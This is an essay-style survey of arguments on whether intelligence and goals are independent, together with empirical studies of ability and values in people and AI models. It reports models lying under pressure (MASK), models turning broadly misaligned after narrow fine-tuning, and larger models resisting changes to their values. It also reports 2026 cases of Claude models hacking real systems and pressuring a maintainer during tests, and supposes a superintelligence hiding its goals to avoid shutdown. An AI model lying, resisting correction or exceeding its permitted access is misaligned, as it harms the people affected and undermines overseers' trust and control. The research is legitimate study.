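*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 forum post, develops Land's claim into something closer to a testable theory. It grants that intelligence does not imply human morality and that a paperclip maximiser is a possible mind. But it denies that a machine that reflects on itself and keeps improving would stay bound to a simple goal it picked up by accident in training. It predicts that competition in a varied world would favour machines whose goals lead directly to more intelligence, more options and a better understanding of the world.

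Competition may work against a goal like maximising paperclips, mainly because the goal is hard to keep. A paperclip maximiser has to learn enough physics, biology and economics to beat its rivals. As its understanding of the world changes, it has to keep the concept of a paperclip, which appears nowhere in fundamental physics. It has to keep caring about paperclips after learning that it wants them only because of an accident. It must also reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, while its rivals can accept them.

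Even a small disadvantage could matter if the competition lasted long enough. Suppose two machines start with equal resources. The first machine's only goal is to become more capable, and its resources grow by 10% in each round. The second machine's goal is to make paperclips, and its resources grow by 9% because it uses some of them to look after that goal. After 100 rounds the first machine would have about 2.5 times as much as the second, and after 1,000 rounds more than 9,000 times as much.

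This calculation assumes that the paperclip machine diverts resources to paperclips in every round, and it might not have to. A patient machine would make no paperclips while it had rivals. It would study, build and defend itself exactly as they did, and start on the paperclips once it was safe. Its only extra burden would be remembering its goal, which might take up a tiny fraction of its memory. According to the post, a machine can pursue knowledge and resources "for now" without valuing them for their own sake, but this arrangement is unlikely to last through repeated reflection and unforeseen changes.

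Some of the post's evidence comes from humans. Evolution gave our ancestors an urge to explore the next valley, and their descendants mapped the radiation left over from the Big Bang. An urge for status led to rockets, abstract mathematics and chess obsessions that ruin people's lives. These examples do suggest that simple urges broaden as minds grow, but they broaden in many directions, and some, such as monastic life, don't obviously lead towards maximum intelligence. One commenter pointed out that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course in quantum mechanics, although it overturns their picture of reality. The post's author replied that a university course doesn't make anyone vastly more intelligent. That is fair, but nobody has ever become vastly more intelligent, so the argument has no good human test case.

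Valuing intelligence would have its own disadvantages. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that intelligence has no single scale, a machine that wants more of it must decide what counts as more, and revise that decision as its concepts change. It might therefore have as much trouble keeping its goal stable as a rival that wants paperclips would. A machine that valued thinking for its own sake might also waste resources on problems whose solutions were useless, while its rivals thought only as much as they needed to.

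Another commenter pointed out that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent, even though they can adapt only slowly through evolution. Small programs that could replicate using very few resources, and copy useful tricks from each other, might defeat much cleverer machines by being fast, numerous and varied. One reply was that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

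Competition may also limit intelligence for a physical reason. Thinking uses energy, so competition tends to remove any intelligence that doesn't bring in at least as much energy as it uses. Once there were no new sources of energy left to discover, the winners might resemble locusts, with just enough intelligence to spread between the stars and consume what they found. Defenders of the post answer that intelligence also finds energy, and that the species that thinks most has taken most of what is available on Earth. Both sides could be right at different times, because intelligence might be a large advantage while there was a lot to discover and a much smaller one afterwards.

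### Whether the competition would continue

Competition can't shape goals once it has ended, which the post treats as the strongest objection to its argument. A machine with a foolish goal might need to win only once, because it could then disable its rivals and keep its goal for good. Writers on AI call a single, unchallenged power a singleton. The post replies that a singleton would still have to repair itself, watch for new dangers and police its own descendants, so it would have to keep thinking. This is probably true, but it shows only that the singleton would need intelligence as a means, and it could use all of that intelligence to protect its paperclips.

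In the comments, the post's author compared a singleton to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds for a time and then decayed, leaving their parts to compete again. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a reason to doubt such comparisons in a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. A pharaoh who wants to conquer a distant country has to send a general, who may decide to become pharaoh himself, and then officials, who may keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it, so the usual limit on the size of empires might disappear, at least on a single planet. Messages between stars take years, which would give a copy time to change, and Millidge expects this drift to limit how far one mind could spread.

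The number of powerful systems may also depend on engineering. *Orthogonality is expensive* describes a trade-off between fully general systems, which could pursue any goal, and specialised ones that need fewer resources. Depending on how steep the trade-off is, the future might contain one general system, several, or many specialists. Selection would have many more systems to act on in the last case.

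### What this would mean for people

If Land or the post is right, the surviving machines will value intelligence above everything else. This would remove one difficulty for people who share that view, because these machines, unlike paperclip maximisers, would value intelligence for its own sake. But their agreement wouldn't show that the machines or their admirers were right about what is valuable. Locusts might win the competition instead. Few people would think better of them for winning, and a successionist who would welcome any winner would be valuing success rather than intelligence.

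The post stresses several times that the theory guarantees nothing for humans. When a commenter warned that a reflective machine might put itself first in any conflict with people, the author replied that the argument was never meant to show that peaceful coexistence was likely. A machine that wanted only to become more intelligent would have as much reason to use our atoms as a paperclip maximiser would.

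If competition wears away a fondness for paperclips because that fondness takes effort to maintain and helps with nothing else, it could wear away a fondness for people for the same reason. Commenters pointed out that researchers who worry about AI have long considered it very hard to keep a goal intact while a mind changes, and that they see this as a large part of why a safe superintelligence is difficult to build.

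The post ends by predicting that a real superintelligence would not use the stars to make paperclips when it could use them to gain "higher capacity for spending stars". But capacity is useful only for doing something. A machine that only ever used its capacity to gain more would resemble a miser who wants banknotes for their own sake. Such a machine may be possible, and might even be common, but its goal would be no less arbitrary than making paperclips.

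### Goals that shift without converging

*The Obliqueness Thesis* (Jessica Taylor, 2024) also rejects Land's view, arguing that a mind's goals shift as its concepts change. Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the possible relationships between intelligence and goals as lines on a graph. If goals are independent of intelligence, the two are at right angles, or "orthogonal". If all minds move towards the same goals as they become more intelligent, they follow a diagonal. Taylor thinks the truth lies at an oblique angle in between, because minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and goals that stay the same.

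Her main argument is that intelligence makes preferences more consistent. Suppose someone prefers juice to tea, coffee to juice and tea to coffee, and will pay a dollar each time to swap a drink for one they prefer. If they start with tea, they will pay for juice, then coffee, then tea again, and end up where they started with three dollars less. A more intelligent person would notice the problem and change their preferences, so their goals would depend partly on their intelligence. But changing any one of the three preferences could solve the problem, and intelligence alone doesn't determine which drink they should rank first.

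Taylor also argues that beliefs and goals are hard to tell apart. The expected utility formula multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility, so we can double one and halve the other without changing any choice. For example, a man might carry an umbrella because he thinks rain is 80% likely and gives getting wet a utility of −10. Or he might think rain is 20% likely and give it a utility of −40. The expected utility of leaving the umbrella at home is −8 in both cases, so we can't tell from his behaviour which is true. Beliefs clearly depend on intelligence, and if there is no clean line between beliefs and goals, Taylor doubts that goals can be fully independent of intelligence. She considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency. The man may have a definite attitude to rain even if nobody watching him can work out what it is.

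In the comments, Taylor wrote that intelligence and values are "probably nearly Diagonal", but admitted that it was unclear what she meant by "nearly". A reader suggested an angle of about 60 degrees. Nobody knows how to measure the angle, so these estimates can't resolve the question, but they illustrate that many positions are possible between the two extremes.

Another reader asked whether Taylor's view makes any practical difference. If superintelligences could end up with various values, only some of them like ours, giving them the right ones would still seem just as important. Taylor answered that it would be less important, because people have less influence than they imagine, and any goal we gave a machine would change in translation as its concepts changed. She thinks it impossible to give a superintelligence the values people already have, and would rather think about modest increases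 in intelligence. But some translations are better than others, and even a small influence on something this important could be worth a lot of effort.

### Values that begin with survival

Francis Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that evolved intelligence is value-laden from the start. Like Land, he begins with natural selection, but his view of AI is almost the opposite of Land's. He thinks values began with the need to stay alive. A bacterium that senses its food getting scarcer changes direction. An animal that tastes something bitter spits it out, so its sense of taste rules out a bad choice that could have killed it. More complex animals can look further ahead, and one that can imagine being scratched by a thorn bush can avoid it without walking into it first. Heylighen emphasises that these mechanisms work at different levels and never add up to a single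 score, such as a number of paperclips.

Heylighen thinks that an intelligence without values of this kind would not know what to do. Everyday decisions involve so many interacting factors that no computer could check every combination. Just 30 yes-or-no factors allow more than a billion. A mind must therefore know what to ignore, and the difficulty of knowing this is called the frame problem. In his view, language models avoid it because they absorb human values as well as knowledge from their training text. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them, and that no real machine could calculate the best way to reach an arbitrary goal the way stories about paperclips suppose.

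But a machine, like an amoralist, could know what matters to people without caring about it. It could learn from human writing which facts tend to be important, and use this knowledge to make paperclips. Heylighen has a good argument against a machine that tries to calculate everything, but not against one that uses learned shortcuts to pursue an inhuman goal.

Heylighen disagrees with Land about AI because developers select systems for being helpful to users rather than for survival. He therefore expects machines that are too eager to please and have no urge to dominate anyone. If the power supply failed, a language model would do nothing to restore it. He calls its preferences "acquired" and contrasts them with the "inherent" values of living things.

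This is a good reason to doubt that today's training would produce an animal's hunger for power, but a weaker reason to feel safe. As the coffee-fetching robot showed, a machine without an urge to survive still has a reason to protect itself if it has a task that it can't finish once somebody stops it. The selection could also change. Programs that had to earn money to pay for their own computing, and copied themselves whenever they made a profit, would face pressures much more like an animal's.

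### Curiosity and boredom

Competition might give all machines certain traits even if it doesn't lead them to the same final goal. Animals that investigate their surroundings learn things that keep them alive, so a superintelligence might have to be curious too. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the useful part of curiosity is estimating how much information is worth, and that a machine can do this without enjoying it.

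Suppose a machine that wants only titanium cubes has to choose between two mines. Mine A will certainly provide enough titanium for 60 cubes. Mine B is equally likely to provide enough for 100 cubes or none, an average of 50. Without further information, the machine would choose A and make 60 cubes. A survey would tell it whether B contains any titanium. Half the time it would then make 100 cubes from B, and the other half it would make 60 from A, an average of 80. The survey therefore adds 20 cubes on average, so the machine will order one if it takes less than 20 cubes' worth of resources.

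Curiosity seems to have an advantage because people often learn useful things that they could not have predicted. Someone might dig at an odd-looking patch of dirt for no particular reason and find buried treasure. But human curiosity is selective too. A strange squawking from the bathroom makes people very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, and finding that their hand is still attached to their wrist doesn't make them curious at all. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could study past cases in which an investigation was unexpectedly useful, work out what they had in common, and set aside some time for similar ones.

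They also think a machine could judge the value of information better than people do. Human curiosity evolved long before science, and it often leads people to the wrong things. For a long time, people were satisfied with the explanation that Thor's anger caused thunderstorms. The real explanation is far more useful, but students often find it boring because of the mathematics. People also spend hours on puzzles that teach them nothing. A machine that already valued information correctly would gain little from also feeling curious.

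Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that every AI will work like this. They accept that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and that machines may investigate surprises for reasons unlike human curiosity or pure calculation. They are more confident that a machine won't have the human form of curiosity, in which people enjoy discovering things, approve of that enjoyment and feel some kinship with a raccoon trying to open a sealed container.

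They make a similar argument about boredom. Boredom stops people from doing the same thing forever, but a machine can decide when to try something new by weighing exploration against exploitation. In the textbook version of this problem, the machine has a limited number of pulls to spend on a row of levers that pay out different amounts. It should test the levers until it has a good idea of how much each one pays, and then keep pulling the best one. Testing ten levers 20 times each takes 200 pulls, which is a fifth of the total if the machine has 1,000 pulls but only 0.02% if it has a million. A machine with a very long future could therefore explore a great deal and still spend nearly all its time repeating itself.

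Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and can use a billion galaxies. It doesn't know in advance which cheesecake is best, so it might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, without ever eating the same cheesecake twice. When further improvements became too small to matter, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat only that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this unbearably dull, but it wouldn't care. While using the first galaxy, it would also have developed any technology that might help, so lacking a taste for novelty wouldn't make it fall behind.

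This example limits the hope Arun raised that an empty goal, such as making paperclips, might still produce an interesting world. Exploration could create much variety at first, but a machine that valued variety only as a means would stop creating it once it was no longer useful.

### Friendship, humour and cooperation

Yudkowsky and Soares think that friendship, honour and humour are also particular human ways of doing jobs that a machine could do differently. There is especially little reason to think that every capable mind needs humour, since scientists still disagree about why it evolved and it may be a side effect of something else. A commenter on Millidge's talk suggested that another species of tool-using omnivore could have had social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

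Millidge expects more overlap between AI and human values, at least if many AIs share power. His talk responds to a fear Scott Alexander described in "Meditations on Moloch", that fierce competition would eliminate every value that doesn't help its holder win. Millidge points out that plankton compete intensely in a largely uniform ocean but haven't evolved into a single best species. An organism that uses energy on one ability has less for others, and when a species becomes very common, its rivals evolve to exploit its weaknesses. He adds that human kindness arose from competition, because groups whose members helped each other defeated individuals who fought alone. Many animals also form friendships and play.

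A simple game shows how competition can reward cooperation. Two traders each choose to be honest or cheat. They get 3 points each if both are honest and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the honest trader gets nothing. If they meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But suppose they meet ten times without knowing which meeting will be the last. Each can start honestly and then copy the other's last choice, and two traders who follow this rule get 30 points each. A trader who always cheats against someone following the rule gets 5 points in the first meeting and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14.

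Millidge thinks this works only if the agents have roughly equal power, can gain something from each other, and remember who cheated. AIs might not meet these conditions. One might be too powerful to need partners. A machine that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples have less to trade than two people with many interests. Machines might also have enough computing power to work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't do that calculation every time.

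The main objection in the comments is that wanting cooperation as a means is different from caring about a partner. A machine might cooperate out of habit without recalculating each time, but such habits are easy to drop. A woman who has walked the same way for decades will change her step as soon as she puts on high heels. If cooperation stopped being useful, a machine that relied on habit might take slightly longer to betray its allies than one that always did the calculation, but neither would ever have cared about them. Another commenter compared such machines to companies, which build reputations, form alliances and keep agreements. Nobody cares about a company for its own sake, and a world that contained only companies would be dead.

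AIs might also cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Humans have learned to work together on a huge scale and still treat many other species badly. In a reply, someone who appears to be Millidge concedes that competition doesn't always produce goodness, though it did produce some in human evolution, and that cooperation between AIs might not include humans or reflect the values we think of as good.

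Millidge's side has a good answer to the objection about friendship. A partner who will stay loyal even when loyalty no longer benefits them is more valuable than one who won't, so real loyalty can be an advantage. People can fake it, but Millidge expects AIs to be able to read each other's thoughts and source code. They might then refuse to work with any machine whose loyalty was conditional. Bostrom similarly acknowledged that an agent might make promise-keeping one of its final goals to win trust. Competition could therefore produce machines that are really loyal to each other. They would have less reason to become loyal to people, who can't inspect them as well and may have little to offer in return.

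### What evidence would separate the two sides

The selection-pressure post lists several results that would count against its theory. The theory would be in doubt if models kept their original training goals even as they became more capable and their understanding of the world changed in major ways, or if machines that could modify themselves protected arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general interest in keeping their options open. It would be wrong if machines that sought intelligence routinely lost to machines with narrow, rigid goals in complex environments.

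Researchers could test the last of these on a small scale by putting agents that seek general ability into the same simulated world as agents that want some useless token, and varying how much there is to discover. On Land's view, the ability-seekers would win almost everywhere. If the commenter who brought up ants is right, they would often lose to simpler agents that copied themselves faster, especially in worlds with few surprises. The token-seekers should also have a chance to grow before they start collecting tokens, since the dispute is partly about whether a patient machine is disadvantaged by its goal.

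To find out whether a machine has something like curiosity, researchers could show it a locked box just before the end of its task, when nothing inside could help. A machine that only calculates the value of information would leave the box alone, while a curious one might give something up to open it. Researchers could test for friendship in a similar way, by telling a machine that it was about to deal with its partner for the last time and that nobody would ever find out what it did. If it had cooperated only as a means to other goals, it should now cheat. For this test to work, the machine would have to believe what it was told and have enough time to notice that its habit of cooperating no longer helped it.

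A language model might pass these tests because it picked up curiosity or friendship from human writing, so its passing would not prove that every capable mind develops them. A fair test of Millidge's argument would need agents that had learned only by competing with each other, without any human writing.

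## Evidence on ability and values in people and AI models

Nobody can observe a superintelligence, but researchers have measured how ability relates to conduct in people and in today's AI models. Their results bear on the independence claim, that we can predict almost nothing about a mind's goals from its intelligence. They add little to the question of whether a brilliant mind with terrible goals is possible.

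### Intelligence and the dark triad

Psychologists call three unpleasant traits the "dark triad". Machiavellians coldly manipulate other people, narcissists think they are superior to everyone else, and psychopaths lack empathy and remorse. Two opposite hypotheses describe how these traits might relate to intelligence. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that clever people exploit others more because they can get away with it. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that people manipulate others when they lack the ability to succeed in other ways.

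*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with 10,313 people and found no support for the idea that Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy go with either higher or lower intelligence. The average correlations between intelligence and the three traits ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Machiavellianism went with slightly higher intelligence among students (0.08) and slightly lower intelligence among other adults (−0.04). The review left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, and it relied on self-report questionnaires, which a skilled manipulator might answer falsely.

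A later review, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), drew on 143 studies, many of them of offenders. It found a correlation of −0.075 between intelligence and psychopathy across 34,253 people, and no correlation distinguishable from zero between intelligence and narcissism or Machiavellianism. The correlation with psychopathy is very weak. If intelligence and psychopathy both followed a bell curve, the most psychopathic 1% of people would have an average IQ of about 97, and roughly four in ten of them would be cleverer than the average person. The link came from the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy, while manipulative charm had no relationship with intelligence.

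Michels also pooled the raw data from seven studies, with 966 people, and found a much stronger correlation of −0.32. Separately, most of the seven had shown a correlation of only about −0.1. Michels suspects that each study covered too narrow a range of people to reveal the full relationship. But pooling can also create a correlation, for example if one study recruited people with low IQs and high psychopathy scores and another recruited the reverse.

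Other results are mixed. In a sample of 701 people, the website Clearer Thinking found that those with higher IQs were somewhat less narcissistic (−0.20) and less sadistic (−0.24), but no less Machiavellian. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites a meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones that links Machiavellianism with greater skill at solving unfamiliar problems. Overall, cleverer people may be slightly less cruel and impulsive, but the difference is too small to be much use in judging any particular person. Part of the difference may come from thin intelligence, since someone who plans well can see that impulsive crime usually leaves the criminal worse off.

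### Whether ethics professors behave better

If understanding morality motivates people to act on it, we might expect ethics professors to behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked the professors about eight matters, including voting, eating meat, giving to charity and staying in touch with their mothers. For some of these, they could also check what the professors actually did.

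Researchers sent the professors emails like those students send and counted the replies. Ethicists answered 62% and non-philosophers 58%, which is not a significant difference, according to the bioethics news site BioEdge. Professors who said they answered at least 98% of student emails answered about 64% of the test emails. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust review the published quantitative studies, all of which they led, and conclude that ethicists behave on average just like other professors. In one study, ethicists were also no more likely to live up to their own moral views.

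This fits the externalist view that a person can know what is right and not care much about it. But ethicists specialize in difficult questions, and knowing that students deserve a reply takes no special training. The professors in these studies probably all understood everyday morality about equally well, so comparing them can't show what would happen to a mind that understood morality far better than any of them.

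### Intelligence and cooperation

A large set of experiments seems to point the other way. For *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos recruited 792 people, mostly students at the University of Warwick. In the main experiment, participants took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play games for money. The researchers separated the high scorers from the low scorers without explaining how they had formed the groups.

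One game had the same structure as the two traders' dilemma. Each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Everyone then changed partners.

The two groups began by cooperating at about the same rate. Over the session, the high scorers' rate rose to 80–90%, while the low scorers' stayed at about 40%. The high scorers do not seem to have been kinder, since both groups gave similar answers when asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. The main difference was that low scorers more often defected when cooperation was already working, which gained them 2 points immediately but lost them more later. In games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain,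 the groups did about equally well.

Patience earned more points because defecting could end a partner's cooperation. Suppose your partner will cooperate until you defect, and then defect for the rest of the game. Over four rounds, you would earn 4 × 48 = 192 points by always cooperating and 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 by always defecting. The researchers also ran a version with only a 50% chance of another round, so games averaged two rounds. Over two rounds, the totals are 96 and 75, so the advantage of cooperating falls from 67 points to 21. In this version, the high scorers mostly cooperated no more than the low scorers, and both groups cooperated little.

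Intelligence therefore helped people find a profitable arrangement and stick to it, which is the purpose of thin intelligence, but it didn't make them care more about their partners. In a follow-up by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, players learned how intelligent their partners were. Cooperation fell because the more intelligent players put less trust in partners who were less able. The same problem could arise with a superintelligence, which would know that people were less able than it was.

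### Preferences in larger models

AI models differ in ability more than people do, and researchers can retrain them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders. Then they looked for a set of numbers that would explain each model's choices, giving every outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*):

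P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If the average utility is 2 for the parrot and 1 for property rights, and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the parrot about 76% of the time. A model has coherent preferences if one set of utilities and spreads also predicts choices that the researchers did not use to fit them.

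More capable models had more coherent preferences. The largest ones had circular preferences, like those of the person who kept paying to swap drinks, in fewer than 1% of cases. The models' preferences also became more alike as ability rose. More capable models were more averse to AIs gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring. But they were also more averse to having their own values changed, as Bostrom predicted in his argument about goal-content integrity. The choices of one leading model, GPT-4o, implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

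Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the growing agreement between models comes from developers training large models on much the same text. Someone who thinks that intelligence leads to moral truth might instead see the agreement as evidence for that view, but few people would accept GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives as a moral truth.

Three papers from June 2026 raise doubts about how deep these preferences go:

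- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and could predict 94% of the choices it held back. But it found a gap between what the models said they preferred and how they behaved.
- *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the statements by degrees to see whether a model's preferences carried over to new cases. GPT-5.4 was coherent 58.6% of the time and its smaller sibling, GPT-5.4-Mini, 74.3%, so more scale did not bring more coherence. Whether a model reasoned before answering seemed to matter more than its size.
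- *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently depending on the setting in which they are working.

Even if models' preferences do become more coherent as their ability rises, that doesn't show that their values are getting better, because a paperclip maximiser would have perfectly coherent preferences.

### Accuracy and honesty

Honesty is a more direct test of whether more capable models have better values, but it is easy to confuse with knowledge, since a model that gives more true answers may simply know more. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated the two. They first gave a model a reason to say something false, such as by asking it to write a press statement for someone with something to hide. They then asked it about the same fact neutrally to find out what it believed. They counted the model as lying if its statement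 contradicted its belief. If it believed a falsehood and repeated it, they counted it as inaccurate but honest.

On 1,500 such examples, Grok 2 lied 63% of the time, GPT-4o 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 27%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

This counts against the hope that honesty comes automatically with ability, but it doesn't show that ability causes lying. Ren and colleagues think the more honest models probably scored better because of their developers' choices. Many of the lies may also have come from obedience, since a model that writes a false press statement is doing what the user wants, and more capable models tend to follow instructions better. The models tested were current in early 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

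### Narrow training that changed wider conduct

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that it could be surprisingly easy to change a model's values without damaging its ability, which should be hard if ability keeps those values in place. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (gave the finished model some extra training) on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it suggested violence as a quick way to make money and advocated the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment", and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

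Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, notes that in the original work, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So the security flaws alone probably did not cause the effect. Slipping them into a program without warning is what a bad assistant does, and the model may have learned to be one in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with subtle errors having slightly more effect than obvious ones.

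*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models after narrow training in medicine, finance and sports. On other subjects, 27%, 35% and 27% of their answers were misaligned, but most were still acceptable.

Perhaps the extra training simply makes models worse at everything. To find out, Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 narrow datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training. They measured the change in each behaviour as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

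Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, if a model deceived people in 10% of its answers before the training and 37% afterward, its score would be 0.27 / 0.9 = 0.3. Average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relationship to model size. Training on good answers to the same questions made almost no difference.

Llama-3.3-70B is the most telling case. Its average score was 0.306, a large change for the worse, but its results on three tests of ability fell by only 1.7 percentage points. It also gave more confused answers than before, so its abilities were only largely intact. Six of the eight models lost no more than 1.7 points on the ability tests. Ministral-3-14B lost the most, 6.7 points, so some of its apparent misconduct may have been incompetence. The two newest models were the most resistant, which might be good news, but the training may not have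 reached most of the system in one of them.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the wider misconduct inside the models. They found internal patterns linked to personas that deceive, manipulate or use sarcasm. Strengthening a single pattern made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting patterns in a misaligned model restored it almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. The models had apparently learned from human writing how to be villains.

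### How more capable models fail

A paperclip maximiser would fail people in the same way every time, because it would always pursue the same wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether real models' mistakes become more like this as the models improve. They split a model's error into bias² and variance, and calculated what share of it was variance.

Darts can illustrate how error splits into bias and variance. One player's throws land on average 3 cm to the left of the bullseye, with a variance of 1 square cm around that point. The mean squared error is 3² + 1 = 10 square cm, of which 10% is variance. Another player's throws are centred on the bullseye with a variance of 10 square cm, so the total error is the same but all of it is variance. A paperclip maximiser would resemble the first player, because most of its error would be bias.

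On science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, variance accounted for a larger share of models' errors as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models' mistakes were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

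This is some evidence against the paperclip story as a forecast, but the share of variance can be misleading. If the first darts player cut the bias from 3 cm to 1 cm and kept the same scatter, the share of variance would rise from 10% to 50%, even though the player had improved. A model could also make fewer mistakes of both kinds and still look more erratic by this measure.

Rare failures can also do more harm as models become more capable. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests measuring expected harm as ε × *r*^*t*, where ε is the share of cases in which a model misbehaves, *r* is the factor by which the harm from each case grows per period, and *t* is the number of periods. If misbehaviour fell from 2% to 1% over two periods while the harm from each case tripled in each period, expected harm would still rise more than fourfold, from 0.02 to 0.01 × 9 = 0.09.

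### The security-test incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and the usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents independently.

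The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar experience with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 122 test runs, it found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes attempts to deceive and pressure the maintainer of an open-source project. The institute knows of no resulting harm.

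Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately given Claude internet access, whereas the instructions in Anthropic's own tests described a simulation without it.

If a model believed its target was a real person, accepted that attacking would be harmful and attacked anyway, it would show the gap between moral knowledge and moral motivation that philosophers illustrate with the amoralist. A model that thought it was in a simulation may only have been wrong about the facts. That mistake would be a poor excuse if the model had any doubt about being in a simulation, because a person who is 90% sure a gun is unloaded still shouldn't fire it at anyone.

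### What links ability and values in AI models

Optimists can point out that a language model acquires its abilities and its values from the same source. It has to learn something about grief to predict the next line of a condolence letter, and what people think is fair to predict an argument about fairness. Most models behave decently most of the time, and many of the failures in these studies appeared only after researchers trained a model on bad examples or put it under pressure. If a little bad training can worsen a model's conduct more broadly, a little good training might improve it.

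Emergent misalignment suggests that a model's values are linked to one another, so developers may find it difficult to build a model that writes treacherous code but is kind in every other way. It doesn't show that values are linked to ability. If they were, it would have been hard for Llama-3.3-70B's conduct to change so much with so little loss of skill.

Most people who know a great deal about the human body want patients to live, because medical schools teach anatomy and also select students who care about patients. But someone could learn the same anatomy to become a better torturer. Similarly, ability and good values go together in today's AI models because of the models' data and training, and the connection is only as reliable as those are. Other people could break it on purpose, and developers could weaken it by accident, for example by rewarding success at tasks so heavily that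 it outweighs what the model learned from human writing.

### Why no present model settles the case of superintelligence

Current models are weak evidence for or against the claim that a superintelligence with alien goals is possible. A misaligned model today is not a superintelligence, and a thousand well-behaved models would not show that a badly behaved one can't exist. Current models are better evidence of what developers are likely to build, as long as future systems resemble them.

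That condition may not hold. Nearly all the models in these studies learned from human writing, so they are a narrow sample for finding out what minds in general want. The trends could also change beyond the range researchers have measured. Ren and colleagues mention such a change in AI, where models repeated popular misconceptions more often as they got larger, then less often as they got larger still.

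Comparing released models also mixes up several causes, because larger models usually differ in their data and training too. A cleaner experiment would train models of many sizes on the same text, then train some models of each size on examples of kind behaviour and others on examples of cruel behaviour. If values depend only on training, the largest models trained on cruel examples should be as cruel as the smallest. If greater ability leads towards human values, the cruel examples should change the larger models less, or the change should fade afterwards.

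Even that experiment would measure conduct, which is an uncertain guide to final goals. A model that breaks into a company's systems may have no hostile goal and just be careless about its task. Good conduct is even harder to interpret in a very capable system. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips, and knew that people would switch it off if they found out, would have every reason to give the same answers as one that cared about people.

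## What people value besides intelligence

To care about people, a superintelligence would have to care about at least some of what people care about, and most of that is not intelligence. Value pluralism is the view that several things have intrinsic value and do not reduce to one. A pluralist may think, for example, that friendship and justice are both good in themselves, and that neither is merely a means to the other or to something else, such as pleasure. If pluralism is true, intelligence is at most one good among several.

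### Frankena's list

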